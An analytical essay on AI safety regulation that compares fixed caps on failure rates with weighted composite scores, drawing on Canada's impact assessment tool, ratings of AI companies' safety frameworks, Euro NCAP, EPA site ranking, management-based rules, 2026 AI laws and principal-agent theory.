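### Rewarding improvement beyond a pass

If a standard caps the rate at which a system may leak private data at 3 percent, a developer whose system leaks it 2.9 percent of the time gains nothing from the regulator by reducing the rate to 0.5 percent. Under a weighted score, the same reduction lowers the total and may turn a fail into a pass.

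This advantage is limited because a score with a single pass mark also stops rewarding improvement once the total is under the limit. The developer can also offset a reduction in one risk by letting another rise. To keep rewarding improvement below the limit, a regulator has to attach graded rewards to the score, such as a published rating like the stars on food packets, a lower fee or lighter duties.

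### Building a score

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides the construction of an index into ten steps, from deciding what it should measure to presenting the results. The handbook is a guide to ranking countries, but a regulator scoring AI systems would have to follow much the same steps. Nardo was one of its main authors and Munda supplied the material on aggregation, so its treatment of weights as trade-offs is not independent support for their earlier paper.

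The arithmetic begins with scaling, which puts measurements with different units or ranges on a common scale. One common method, called min-max, gives the lowest result in the group a 0 and the highest a 1, and places the others in between:

> scaled result = (result − lowest result) ÷ (highest result − lowest result)

Suppose the systems on the market give dangerous instructions between 1 and 3 percent of the time and leak private data between 0 and 20 percent of the time. If each measure is scaled from the lowest rate on the market to the highest, one percentage point is half of the scale for dangerous instructions but a twentieth of the scale for leaks. With equal weights, a ten-point fall in leaks is needed to offset a one-point rise in dangerous instructions. If a new system then enters the market and gives dangerous instructions 21 percent of the time, the first scale stretches to 20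 points, and a one-point fall in leaks is enough, even though the weights have not changed.

A regulator can avoid this by dividing each result by a fixed reference level, such as the caps of 2, 5 and 3 percent that the earlier example used for dangerous instructions, unequal error rates and leaks. System X, at nine tenths of every cap, then averages 0.9. System Y, which gives dangerous instructions 6 percent of the time but does very well otherwise, averages 1.09. With a limit of 1, Y fails, whereas it passed when the regulator averaged the raw percentages. Y would pass again if it reduced dangerous instructions to 5.4 percent.

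The regulator then sets the weights, which the OECD regards as value judgements however they are chosen. Most indices use equal weights, which can hide a lack of evidence or agreement about better ones. Alternatively, experts can distribute a budget of points among the indicators. This works best with no more than 10 or 12 indicators, because experts find it hard to compare more. China's AI standard lists 31 risks, which would be far too many for this method.

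The last step is to combine the weighted results. Simple addition suits indicators that share a unit, according to the OECD. Geometric aggregation, which multiplies the results together, makes a bad result harder to offset. For example, a system with safety scores of 90, 90 and 10 out of 100 has an ordinary average of 63 but a geometric average of 43. A system with 60 on all three averages 60 under both methods, so they rank the two systems differently.

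A regulator that measures failures has to convert failure rates into safety scores before taking a geometric average. A geometric average of the failure rates themselves favours a system with one very low rate. On the raw percentages, X has a geometric average of 2.8 and Y has 1.1, so Y looks even better than it does under simple addition.

Even with a sound formula, a metric's stated weight may differ from its real influence. A metric on which every system does equally well cannot affect the ranking, however large its weight. Overlap between metrics can also change their influence. If a regulator weights dangerous instructions, leaked names and leaked addresses equally, and the two kinds of leak always rise and fall together, privacy effectively has two thirds of the weight.

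Overlap between indicators is not always a mistake. The OECD cites the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. These might measure the same thing twice or two different aspects of how firms adopt technology, and the correlation alone does not show which. The OECD's handbook recommends recalculating an index with other plausible weights and methods to see how much the results change. If an AI system passes under some plausible weights and fails under others, the regulator at least knows that the verdict depends on the choice of weights.

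### Canada's impact score

Since 2019, Canadian federal departments have had to score automated systems that make or help make decisions about the public, such as decisions on benefits and immigration. They use the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to mitigate it. Kaye (2025) reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that officials set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others.

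| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A system's total score, as a percentage of 169 points, places it in one of four levels. Level I goes up to 25 percent, Level II to 50, Level III to 75 and Level IV to 100. The questions on data can add more points than those on impact, which cover rights, health, economic interests and whether the effects are reversible. A system with the maximum 60 points for decision and impact, but none elsewhere, would score 36 percent, which is Level II. That combination is unlikely, but it shows how low scores in other areas can lower the level of a system with a severe impact.

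Mitigation is scored separately, out of 77 points. A department that earns at least 80 percent of them, which takes 62 points, may deduct 15 percent from the system's risk score, but a department with fewer points may deduct nothing.

A high level triggers extra duties, beginning with outside review at Level II, but does not ban the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert at Levels II and III, and at least two experts and two independent reports at Level IV. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level III system also needed approval from the deputy head, who runs the department, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The amendments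 proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept both approvals and required a less senior official to sign off on systems at the lower levels.

Mitigation points can therefore offset a serious risk, within limits. Suppose a system has 95 risk points, or 56 percent, which puts it in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to about 81, or 48 percent, which puts it in Level II. Under the 2024 rules, it could then decide cases without direct human involvement. The deduction cannot lower a system by more than one level, and a system with more than about 90 percent of the risk points stays in Level IV regardless of mitigation.

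The deduction also isn't tied to the risk that caused the high score. A department can earn it largely through privacy and data-quality measures when the main danger is to people's health. It could even earn the deduction while scoring zero on the four consultation questions, which are worth 10 points, because the other mitigation questions offer 67. By contrast, carrying out the duties that come with a level does not lower the level, so a department that already has human review is still required to have it.

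The score depends on the department's own answers. The Government of Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, which makes a system look safer when the question is about risk. Peer reviewers must verify the answers and confirm the level, but only from Level II upwards, so a system wrongly placed in Level I gets no such review. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the employment insurance workload records 30 risk points under an older version of the questionnaire. The system was in Level I and needed no peer review. Nothing suggests that this score was wrong, but the process would be unlikely to catch an error.

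Kaye thinks it is still unclear whether the scoring works as intended. Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, and William Tao, an immigration lawyer she interviewed, found them useful mainly for their details. An analysis released with one of them helped him and other lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how a triage tool sorted applicants, which they could not have learned from the total score.

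### Scoring AI companies' safety policies

Researchers have also used weighted scores to compare AI companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They work at or with SaferAI, a non-profit, and took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, depending on how fully and firmly the policy addressed it, so "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

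The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then checked the results for consistency. Some criteria let a company reach the same goal in different ways, and for these the researchers took the higher of two marks instead of adding them.

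The median company scored 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, so the low scores measure how far companies are from mature industries and do not mean that a company is 18 percent safe.

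When two companies have similar scores, their order can depend on the weights. Meta scored 21 percent overall and Google DeepMind 20 percent, although Google DeepMind scored higher on risk treatment, 27 percent to 20. If risk treatment counted for half of the total and each of the other groups for a sixth, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22.5 percent to 20.8. AI Lab Watch, which uses evidence beyond written policies, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

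When a score has several layers, the weights multiply, and an individual criterion can end up with very little influence. A related table that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025 shows how this works. One criterion concerns whether a company states, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept. It has 33 percent of the weight within a subgroup, which has 80 percent of a larger group, which has 35 percent of risk analysis, which in turn has 25 percent of the total:

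> 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.80 × 0.33 ≈ 0.023

A company that went from saying nothing about its risk tolerance to stating it perfectly would gain about 2.3 points out of 100. A policy of halting development when the necessary safeguards are not ready has a weight of about 3.3 percent. Readers who saw only the top layer would probably not guess that a company could refuse to make that commitment and lose so few points.

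The same table also shows a low mark offsetting a high one. xAI had the highest mark for setting a risk tolerance, at 57 percent, compared with 24 percent for the next company. But it scored only 18 percent for putting the tolerance into practice, which counts for nearly twice as much, so its overall mark for risk analysis was 31 percent, below Meta's and OpenAI's.

These scores rate what companies have written and do not measure harm. A company can score well for a danger threshold that is far too high, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, or for promises it does not keep. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its policy had promised. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. A regulator could use such a score to decide which companies to question first, but not to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

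### Accuracy and hidden weights

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or law enforcement, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy", but gives no number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer cannot meet this requirement by technical means alone. Somebody has to choose what to measure, how to balance the measurements, which data to test on and what results are good enough. Each choice involves a judgement about which errors matter most.

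The main example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One app claimed 99.8 percent accuracy, but melanoma is so rare that a program that always reported "no melanoma" could reach a similar figure across the whole population. Accuracy counts every error equally, whether it sends a healthy person for an unnecessary examination or leaves a cancer untreated.

Developers therefore often report two other measures. Recall is the share of actual melanomas that the system finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that turn out to be melanoma. A popular single figure, the F1 score, combines the two by taking their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. The following hypothetical detectors each examine 10,000 people, of whom 100 have melanoma:

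| | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector P | 10 | 810 | 91.8% | 0.18 |
| Detector Q | 90 | 1 | 99.1% | 0.18 |
| Always answers "no" | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |

Q has the highest accuracy of the three and P the lowest. P and Q have the same F1 score, although Q misses nine times as many cancers as P. A patient or an inspector who saw only one of these figures could not tell what kind of mistake the detector makes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that combined figures make a developer's priorities harder to inspect, and that separate results serve the AI Act's documentation rules better.

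Supporters of scores can answer that the F1 score is a bad example because its formula obscures the exchange rate between missed melanomas and false alarms. In an ordinary weighted sum, that rate is explicit. P is the better detector if a missed melanoma counts as more than about ten false alarms, and Q is better if it counts as fewer. Doctors and patients can argue about that number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that weighted sums show priorities more clearly than F-scores do, but point out that the sums become complicated when many metrics need different weights. Some ethicists also reject the assumption that enough false alarms can be as bad as a death.

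A regulator that sets a threshold for each metric instead of combining them still has to rank the harms, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe. Suppose it has to choose between two pairs of caps for this population. The first allows 20 missed melanomas and 500 false alarms, and the second allows 10 missed melanomas and 900 false alarms. If the regulator picks the second because it will accept up to 400 more false alarms to find ten more cancers, it has given each missed cancer at least 40 times the weight of a false alarm, perhaps without noticing.

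Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different things. The complaint that a single figure hides priorities is about what a developer or regulator publishes. Publishing the weights and every separate result would largely answer it, but would not change the decision. If a missed melanoma counted as five false alarms, detector Q would still beat P, though everyone could see why. With caps, the separate results are visible from the start, but readers may not know why one cap is strict and another loose unless the regulator explains.

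Neither design can use the same numbers for every use. A detector that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should miss fewer melanomas than the dermatologist does, while one that supplements visits to a family doctor could be useful even if held to a lower standard. The AI Act allows for this by tying accuracy to a system's intended purpose. Its documentation rules require developers to name and justify their metrics and to report accuracy for particular groups of people, but do not explicitly require a separate result for each metric.

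## Two other answers: minimums combined with a score, and rules on risk management

A regulator can combine caps with a weighted score, letting developers offset one risk against another but refusing any system that does badly enough on a single risk. Euro NCAP takes this approach when it rates the safety of new cars in Europe. A regulator can also require developers to find and control their own risks without setting the results they must achieve, as nearly all European and American AI law does.

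In the earlier example of three failure rates, suppose the regulator keeps the limit of 3.0 on the average and adds a loose cap on each rate: 4 percent for dangerous instructions, 10 percent for unequal error rates and 6 percent for leaked data. System Y now fails because it gives dangerous instructions 6 percent of the time. A system with rates of 3.5, 2 and 2 percent passes, so developers can still trade some of one risk for another. A system just under all three caps would average nearly 6.7 and fail, so the limit on the average prevents individually tolerable risks from adding up to an intolerable total.

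### A minimum in every area

Euro NCAP crash-tests cars and awards them up to five stars. The stars are advice to buyers and do not decide whether a manufacturer may sell the car. Under the *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car gets a score out of 100 in each of four stages. Safe Driving includes seat-belt reminders and driver monitoring, and Crash Avoidance covers automatic braking and lane-keeping. Crash Protection measures injuries to the people in the car and to pedestrians and cyclists, and Post-Crash Safety measures how well the car helps rescuers.

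Within a stage, the points add up, so a good result can offset a bad one. But to earn a given number of stars, a car has to reach a minimum score in each of the four stages, a rule Euro NCAP calls the "worst score principle". From 2028 the minimum for five stars will be 80 in every stage. Until then the first two stages have lower minimums, to give manufacturers time to adapt.

The table compares the 2026 minimums with that year's results for three cars. The results for the CUPRA Raval come from Euro NCAP (2026), and those for the other two cars come from Hesse (2026), in *Euro NCAP 2026*. The weighted average uses Euro NCAP's weights of 20, 20, 50 and 10 percent.

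| | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash Safety | Weighted average | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for five stars | 60 | 70 | 80 | 80 | | |
| Minimum for four stars | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 | | |
| CUPRA Raval | 58 | 66 | 91 | 95 | 79.8 | 4 |
| CUPRA Raval with Safety Pack | 72 | 77 | 91 | 95 | 84.8 | 5 |
| Kia Seltos | 67 | 71 | 84 | 90 | 78.6 | 5 |
| Nissan Leaf | 59 | 58 | 78 | 85 | 70.9 | 4 |

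The Raval, a small electric car, protects people very well in a crash but is 2 points short of five stars in Safe Driving and 4 points short in Crash Avoidance. Euro NCAP lets a car move up to 5 surplus points between neighbouring stages, though only among the first three. The Raval could move 4 surplus points from Crash Protection to reach the 70 it needs in Crash Avoidance. But Safe Driving can receive points only from Crash Avoidance, which has no surplus, so the car gets four stars. With the optional Safety Pack, which adds more driver-assistance technology, it gets five.

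The standard Raval has a higher weighted average than the Kia Seltos, which has five stars. Euro NCAP calculates this average but uses it only to choose the best cars of the year.

The Nissan Leaf seems to owe its fourth star to the borrowing rule, since it is 2 points below the four-star minimum in Crash Avoidance and has points to spare in the stages before and after. Euro NCAP created the rule mainly to make ratings more stable. Without it, a car could lose a star over a point or two in one stage, much as a sound AI system can fail one of many caps by chance. The rule also reflects the overlap between neighbouring stages, which partly deal with the same accidents. Better brakes and better airbags can prevent the same injury, so it makes sense to let one partly make up for the other. This would make less sense for airbags and seat-belt reminders for other journeys, and much less for an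 AI system's results on privacy and on poisons.

Compensation within a stage can still hide a serious weakness. BMW's iX3 scored 86 for Crash Protection and got five stars, but Autotouring (2026), a Luxembourg motoring magazine, points out that it earned only 64 percent of the marks for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, and 17 percent for protecting their pelvises. Excellent side-impact results offset these low marks. Supporters of caps object to scores for this reason, since the airbags that earned the side-impact points don't protect pedestrians.

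Euro NCAP limits such offsets with extra conditions that it calls backstops. A car that gets red, the worst grade, for any part of a person's body cannot have five stars. A car that earns fewer than 10 of the 20 points for pedestrian and cyclist impacts also loses its points for braking automatically when a pedestrian or cyclist is ahead. Under the second condition alone, a car with full marks elsewhere could give pedestrians no protection, lose 20 points in each of two stages and still have 80 in both. The red-grade rule prevents this, but it applies to pedestrians only when every test point for a body part is red, which is presumably how the iX3 kept its fifth star.

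An AI regulator that copied this design would need to be just as careful about which risks it grouped together. It could reasonably add up leaks of names, addresses and telephone numbers within a privacy stage. But if it put leaks and dangerous instructions in one stage called "misuse", a developer could again offset one against the other, however strict the stage's minimum.

### A formula that limits compensation

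A score can also limit compensation without separate minimums. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses such a score, the Hazard Ranking System, to decide which polluted sites to add to its National Priorities List. Listed sites are eligible for cleanup money from the federal Superfund programme.

The system has four pathways by which pollution can reach people or wildlife: groundwater, surface water, soil and air. Inspectors give each a score from 0 to 100, based on how likely a release is, how much toxic waste there is and who or what lies in its way. As EPA's *Section 3*, a training page on the system, explains, EPA then combines the four scores by taking their root mean square. If the pathway scores are a, b, c and d, the formula is:

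> site score = √((a² + b² + c² + d²) ÷ 4)

EPA may list a site that scores 28.50 or more. Squaring makes high scores count for much more than low ones, so a site can reach the cut-off in very different ways:

| Pathway scores | Root mean square | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| 57, 0, 0, 0 | 28.50 | 14.25 |
| 40.31, 40.31, 0, 0 | 28.50 | 20.16 |
| 32.91, 32.91, 32.91, 0 | 28.50 | 24.68 |
| 28.50, 28.50, 28.50, 28.50 | 28.50 | 28.50 |

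Under EPA's formula, a site with only one dangerous pathway reaches the cut-off if it scores 57 out of 100 on that pathway. A site that has 50 on one pathway can reach the cut-off with 7 more points there or about 27 on a second pathway. With an ordinary average and the same cut-off, a site with only one dangerous pathway would need 114 points on it, so EPA could never list a site that had poisoned the local drinking water but left the air, soil and rivers clean.

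The formula also saves work. The federal appeals court decision *Meritor, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, on FindLaw, describes a former wheel-cover factory in Mississippi where solvents had seeped from the ground into the indoor air. That pathway alone gave the site a score of 50, the highest that one pathway can produce, so EPA listed the site in 2018 without scoring the other three. Inspectors can also stop early if the pathway likely to be worst scores below the 28.50 cut-off, because a site's score can never exceed its highest pathway score.

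### From an average to a set of caps

The same method would work for AI if the regulator divided each failure rate by its cap, so that 1 means "exactly at the cap", and limited the root mean square of the results to 1. System X, at nine tenths of every cap, would score 0.9 and pass. System Y would pass only if its rate of dangerous instructions fell from 6 percent to about 3.4 percent.

Squaring is only one choice. A regulator could raise each ratio to the fourth or tenth power, average the results and take the fourth or tenth root. The higher the power, the more the worst result dominates, and the closer the score comes to a set of separate caps:

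| Power | Highest rate of dangerous instructions at which Y passes |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 5.4% |
| 2 (root mean square) | 3.4% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| Separate caps | 2.0% |

Caps and weighted scores are therefore two ends of a scale, and a regulator can choose a point between them depending on how far it will let a reduction in one harm offset an increase in another. But the exponent that sets this point would be hard to explain to the public, and choosing it is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight.

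The protection also weakens as the list of risks grows. Under the root mean square, a system with no failures on three of four risks could reach twice the cap on the fourth and still pass. With 31 risks, the number in China's AI standard, it could reach 5.6 times the cap on one if it had no failures on the others. Using fourth powers instead of squares would cut that to 2.4 times.

The formula also doesn't help with systems that are just inside every cap. The root mean square of several ratios is never larger than the largest of them, so any system that meets all the caps passes, even if it has ten risks just below the limit. A regulator worried about the total would need a limit on the plain sum.

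EPA also uses its score for a more modest purpose than approving a product. According to EPA's *Hazard Ranking System (HRS)*, the scores do not set the order in which sites get cleanup money, because the first inspections collect too little information to show how far the pollution extends or how to respond to it. More detailed studies usually follow. In the Mississippi case, the court repeated an earlier description of the list as a "rough list of priorities, assembled quickly and inexpensively". Regulators could likewise use a root mean square to pick out AI systems that need a closer look, and a wrong score would then do less harm than a wrong approval.

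### Two tests in European law, and the cost of complexity

The European Union's AI Act contains the outline of a combined design. Article 9(5) requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to an acceptable level. A provider with a low total can therefore still fail because of one dangerous fault, and small faults can add up to an unacceptable total.

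But Article 9(5) sets no numerical limits and gives no formula for the overall risk. The provider has to judge, at least at first, whether the risk from each hazard and the overall risk are acceptable, and two providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same fault. To turn the article into a combined performance standard, someone would have to set a cap for each hazard and a method for adding the hazards up.

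That would be a lot of numbers. Euro NCAP's scheme has 20 minimums, one for each of four stages at each of five star levels, and another 20 temporary ones for 2026 and 2027. It also has the borrowing rule, the backstops and points for every test. Euro NCAP warns that any such rating system "can introduce unintended consequences", and offers the backstops as the remedy. A company that fails to get a cap loosened can ask for a lower weight, a more generous offset or a longer transition. Under a purely capped standard, it would have fewer things to ask for, and outsiders could more easily see what it had won.

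Court cases about the Hazard Ranking System suggest that this objection is real but easy to exaggerate. Meritor, the company that had inherited liability for the Mississippi factory, objected that EPA had measured the indoor air before the company installed equipment to keep the vapours out, and that EPA had applied health limits meant for residents to people who only worked there. It also disputed how EPA had scored the waste, but it did not challenge the way EPA combines pathways. The court rejected all of its arguments. In another case, US Magnesium wanted EPA to score each source of air pollution separately and use the highest result, but the court held that the rules required a different calculation.

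Most of these were disputes about measurement that a company could also have raised over a simple cap on solvent in the air. But the judges in the Meritor case called the method "a complicated formula that we need not navigate", and few members of the public will work through the arithmetic if a federal court would rather not.

### The argument against fixing results at all

Some scholars think the debate over caps and scores is misplaced because requiring fixed results suits AI badly. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare fixed rules to roadside barriers, which are useful only if somebody knows where the road goes. They would prefer a rule that works like a dog's leash, letting the developer explore but requiring a person in the firm to keep control of the system at all times.

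They argue that to write a general rule, a regulator needs a fairly stable class of products that cause similar problems for reasons it understands. Helmets and brakes fit this description, but AI does not, because one system looks for skin cancer, another recommends films, and a third writes computer code, drafts letters and answers medical questions. Even systems with the same purpose can differ in structure and training data, and they change when developers update them.

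The harms of AI vary as much as its uses. Coglianese and Crum mention a fatal crash, a girl's suicide after social media showed her material about self-harm, and a recruitment tool that favoured men. A catalogue by MIT researchers lists over 1,000 AI risks. Coglianese and Crum doubt that a regulator could define all the results that matter, or observe them from outside, especially when developers know far more about their systems than officials do.

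Coglianese and Crum also warn that blunt rules can backfire. If a regulator bans race as an input, a model may still discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban may make this harder for the developer to detect. This is a good argument against prescriptive standards, but not against a cap on unequal error rates. Such a cap would apply to the discrimination itself, whichever input caused it, and the developer could still use data on race to find the problem. Coglianese and Crum use "guardrails" for both prescriptive rules and fixed results, which makes the case against caps look stronger than it is.

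They think, however, that a regulator can reasonably hold an AI system to a fixed test when the system has a narrow, well-defined task or is part of a larger machine. An AI-assisted braking system, for instance, should stop a car as well as any other braking system. They expect such tests to be much harder to apply to general-purpose models because people use these models for so many things.

The exception may cover more than they suggest, since a general-purpose model can still face narrow tests. A test of whether a model can complete a particular simulated attack on a company network is well defined, whatever else the model can do. A regulator could cap a few such dangers without setting a cap for each of the 1,000 risks in the catalogue. Coglianese and Crum take a similar position when they say that fixed rules can be combined with management duties where a risk is specific enough. For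 example, the law might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves.

Their case is stronger for dangers that nobody foresaw when the tests were written. A company required to look for new hazards might find a risk that no cap or score covers. Rapid change is also a problem for fixed numbers, though sometimes a manageable one. Euro NCAP raises its minimums on a published timetable. The iX3, which scored 73 for Safe Driving according to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026), would lose its fifth star under the 2028 rules unless BMW improved its standard equipment. But car makers plan years ahead, and an AI regulator that published its caps two years in advance would be guessing what models could do by then.

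### What management-based rules require

Under management-based regulation, as Coglianese and Crum describe it, an AI developer would document what its system is for and list the ways it could fail or cause harm. It would then write procedures for reducing those risks, make its engineers follow them, check whether they worked, and revise the plan when something changed. Managers call this cycle "plan-do-check-act".

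The regulator could require the plan to include particular practices, such as a way for users to report harm, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It could demand to see the records and the training data, or make the developer hire an outside auditor. The duties would be heavier for more dangerous systems and for developers with a bad record. A firm whose earlier model leaked private data might have to monitor the next one more often, publish its test results or get its plan approved.

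Coglianese and Crum apply this to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not consistently classify her as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The person who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is plausible, but a braking test in the dark might have revealed the same fault, and both kinds of rule depend on someone thinking of night conditions beforehand.

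The usual objection is that a firm can produce excellent paperwork and a dangerous product. An inspector can easily confirm that a plan exists, that managers signed it and that staff attended the training. It is much harder to tell whether the plan covers the right hazards, particularly when the firm knows the product better. The firm may also have reasons to avoid looking for hazards. Once it records one, it has to spend money addressing it, and a lawyer may later use the document to show that the firm knew about the hazard.

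A firm may also break its own written policy, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the promised test report. Coglianese and Crum accept that management rules do not guarantee good results. They want audits and regular updates partly because firms otherwise let their risk management weaken.

### Evidence from factories and food

Two studies that Coglianese and Crum cite suggest that management-based rules can do more than generate documents. Bennear (2007) examined laws in 14 American states that required manufacturers to plan how they would cut their use or release of toxic chemicals. Using data on about 31,000 plants, she found that plants subject to these laws had larger drops in releases than other plants and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. The laws did not require particular measures or limit releases, so this is fairly direct evidence that planning itself can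 help. However, the plants reported their own releases, which is a weakness if planning also changed how they counted them.

Minor and Parrett (2017) found fewer illnesses after American juice makers had to adopt hazard plans. This is weaker support for planning on its own, because the juice rule also sets how far processors must reduce germs. Illnesses may have fallen because of the plans, the required reduction or both. If anything, the rule is a good model for combining the two, since each firm must identify its own hazards and also meet a reduction target set by the rule.

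Neither result transfers easily to AI. A factory that studies its waste may discover that it has been throwing away chemicals it paid for, which gives it a reason to act on its plan, whereas discovering that a model can help criminals mostly gives an AI company a reason to delay a product. Researchers could also check whether the earlier rules had worked by counting kilograms of waste and cases of illness. Rare disasters can't be counted this way, so a regulator might not learn that a company's plan was worthless until after a disaster.

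### AI law in December 2026

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly regulate process. None of them sets a numerical cap on an AI system's risks or requires a weighted score. China's standard does set fixed pass rates, although it is formally only recommended.

The European Union's AI Act combines several kinds of rules. It bans some uses outright, such as social scoring by governments. For high-risk systems, it requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management, which includes the two tests in Article 9(5). It also requires these systems to have "appropriate" accuracy, which is a performance standard without a number. For general-purpose models, the Act has a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter define their own tiers of risk for the most capable models and explain which tiers they would accept, so the code requires a process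 in which companies set their own caps.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check what they say. The law uses a 1-billion-dollar figure to define catastrophic risk, but this figure does not cap the risk a developer may take.

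New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply to large developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, beginning in 2028.

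At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, voluntarily committing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027 and will apply to the companies' internal controls, without capping what a model may do.

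| Rule | Type | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Process, with a performance standard that has no number | The provider, at least at first |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Process | The company that signs it |
| California, SB 53 | Process | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Process | The developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Process, with outside audits from 2028 | The developer |
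| White House accord | Process, with outside auditors | The companies |

Audits reduce the risk that a company documents procedures it doesn't follow, provided that auditors have enough access to the models. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework cannot fail the company for choosing a weak one, so a company can follow its framework fully and still release a system that a sensible cap would have stopped.

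Supporters see these laws as a beginning. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Singer and colleagues argue that acting too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed. In their view, SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Incident reports and test results could, for example, help a regulator choose between a cap of 1 percent and one of 4 percent. That will be difficult if every company tests its models differently, so a state that hopes to set caps later has a reason to standardise some tests now.

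## What economic theory predicts about gaming

A developer that needs approval will usually look for the easiest way to get it, which may do little for safety. Economists have modelled this problem for decades, mostly with employers and workers or lenders and borrowers rather than regulators and developers. In their models, caps work better against some forms of gaming and weighted scores work better against others, and the results depend heavily on each model's assumptions.

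### Competing tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure some of them better than others. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills the tests cover. Similarly, a factory worker paid per item may make more items but of lower quality, or stop looking after the machines.

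In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention among tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. The worker dislikes risk, the measurements contain random errors, and pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. Raising the rate for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. They conclude that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on the tasks that compete with it for attention. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when the employer can measure some of the work well.

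A regulator offers approval rather than wages, but an AI developer, like an employee, has limited labor to divide among tasks. If the regulator measures data leaks and nobody measures whether a chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it, pressure to reduce leaks may take engineers away from work on dependence. Both caps and scores have this weakness. It is probably worst when a regulator attaches graded rewards to a score, because the developer then gains from every further reduction in a measured risk. Under a cap, the pressure stops once the developer meets the required level.

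Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can restrict the worker's other activities instead of paying more for the neglected task. A regulator that cannot measure a risk could likewise limit the uses that create it, for instance by keeping children from using a chatbot. Another of their remedies is to give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A management-based rule could do the same by requiring developers to assign separate staff to risks that no test covers.

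### Cheap and expensive improvements

When the regulator measures every risk that matters, the two designs have different effects. Suppose a system scores 10 on both data leaks and dangerous instructions. Each one-point reduction costs $1 million for leaks and $10 million for dangerous instructions. The regulator either caps each score at 6 or limits their sum to 12.

| | Leaks | Dangerous instructions | Sum | Cost to the developer |
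|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before regulation | 10 | 10 | 20 | |
| Under the caps | 6 | 6 | 12 | $44 million |
| Under the score | 2 | 10 | 12 | $8 million |

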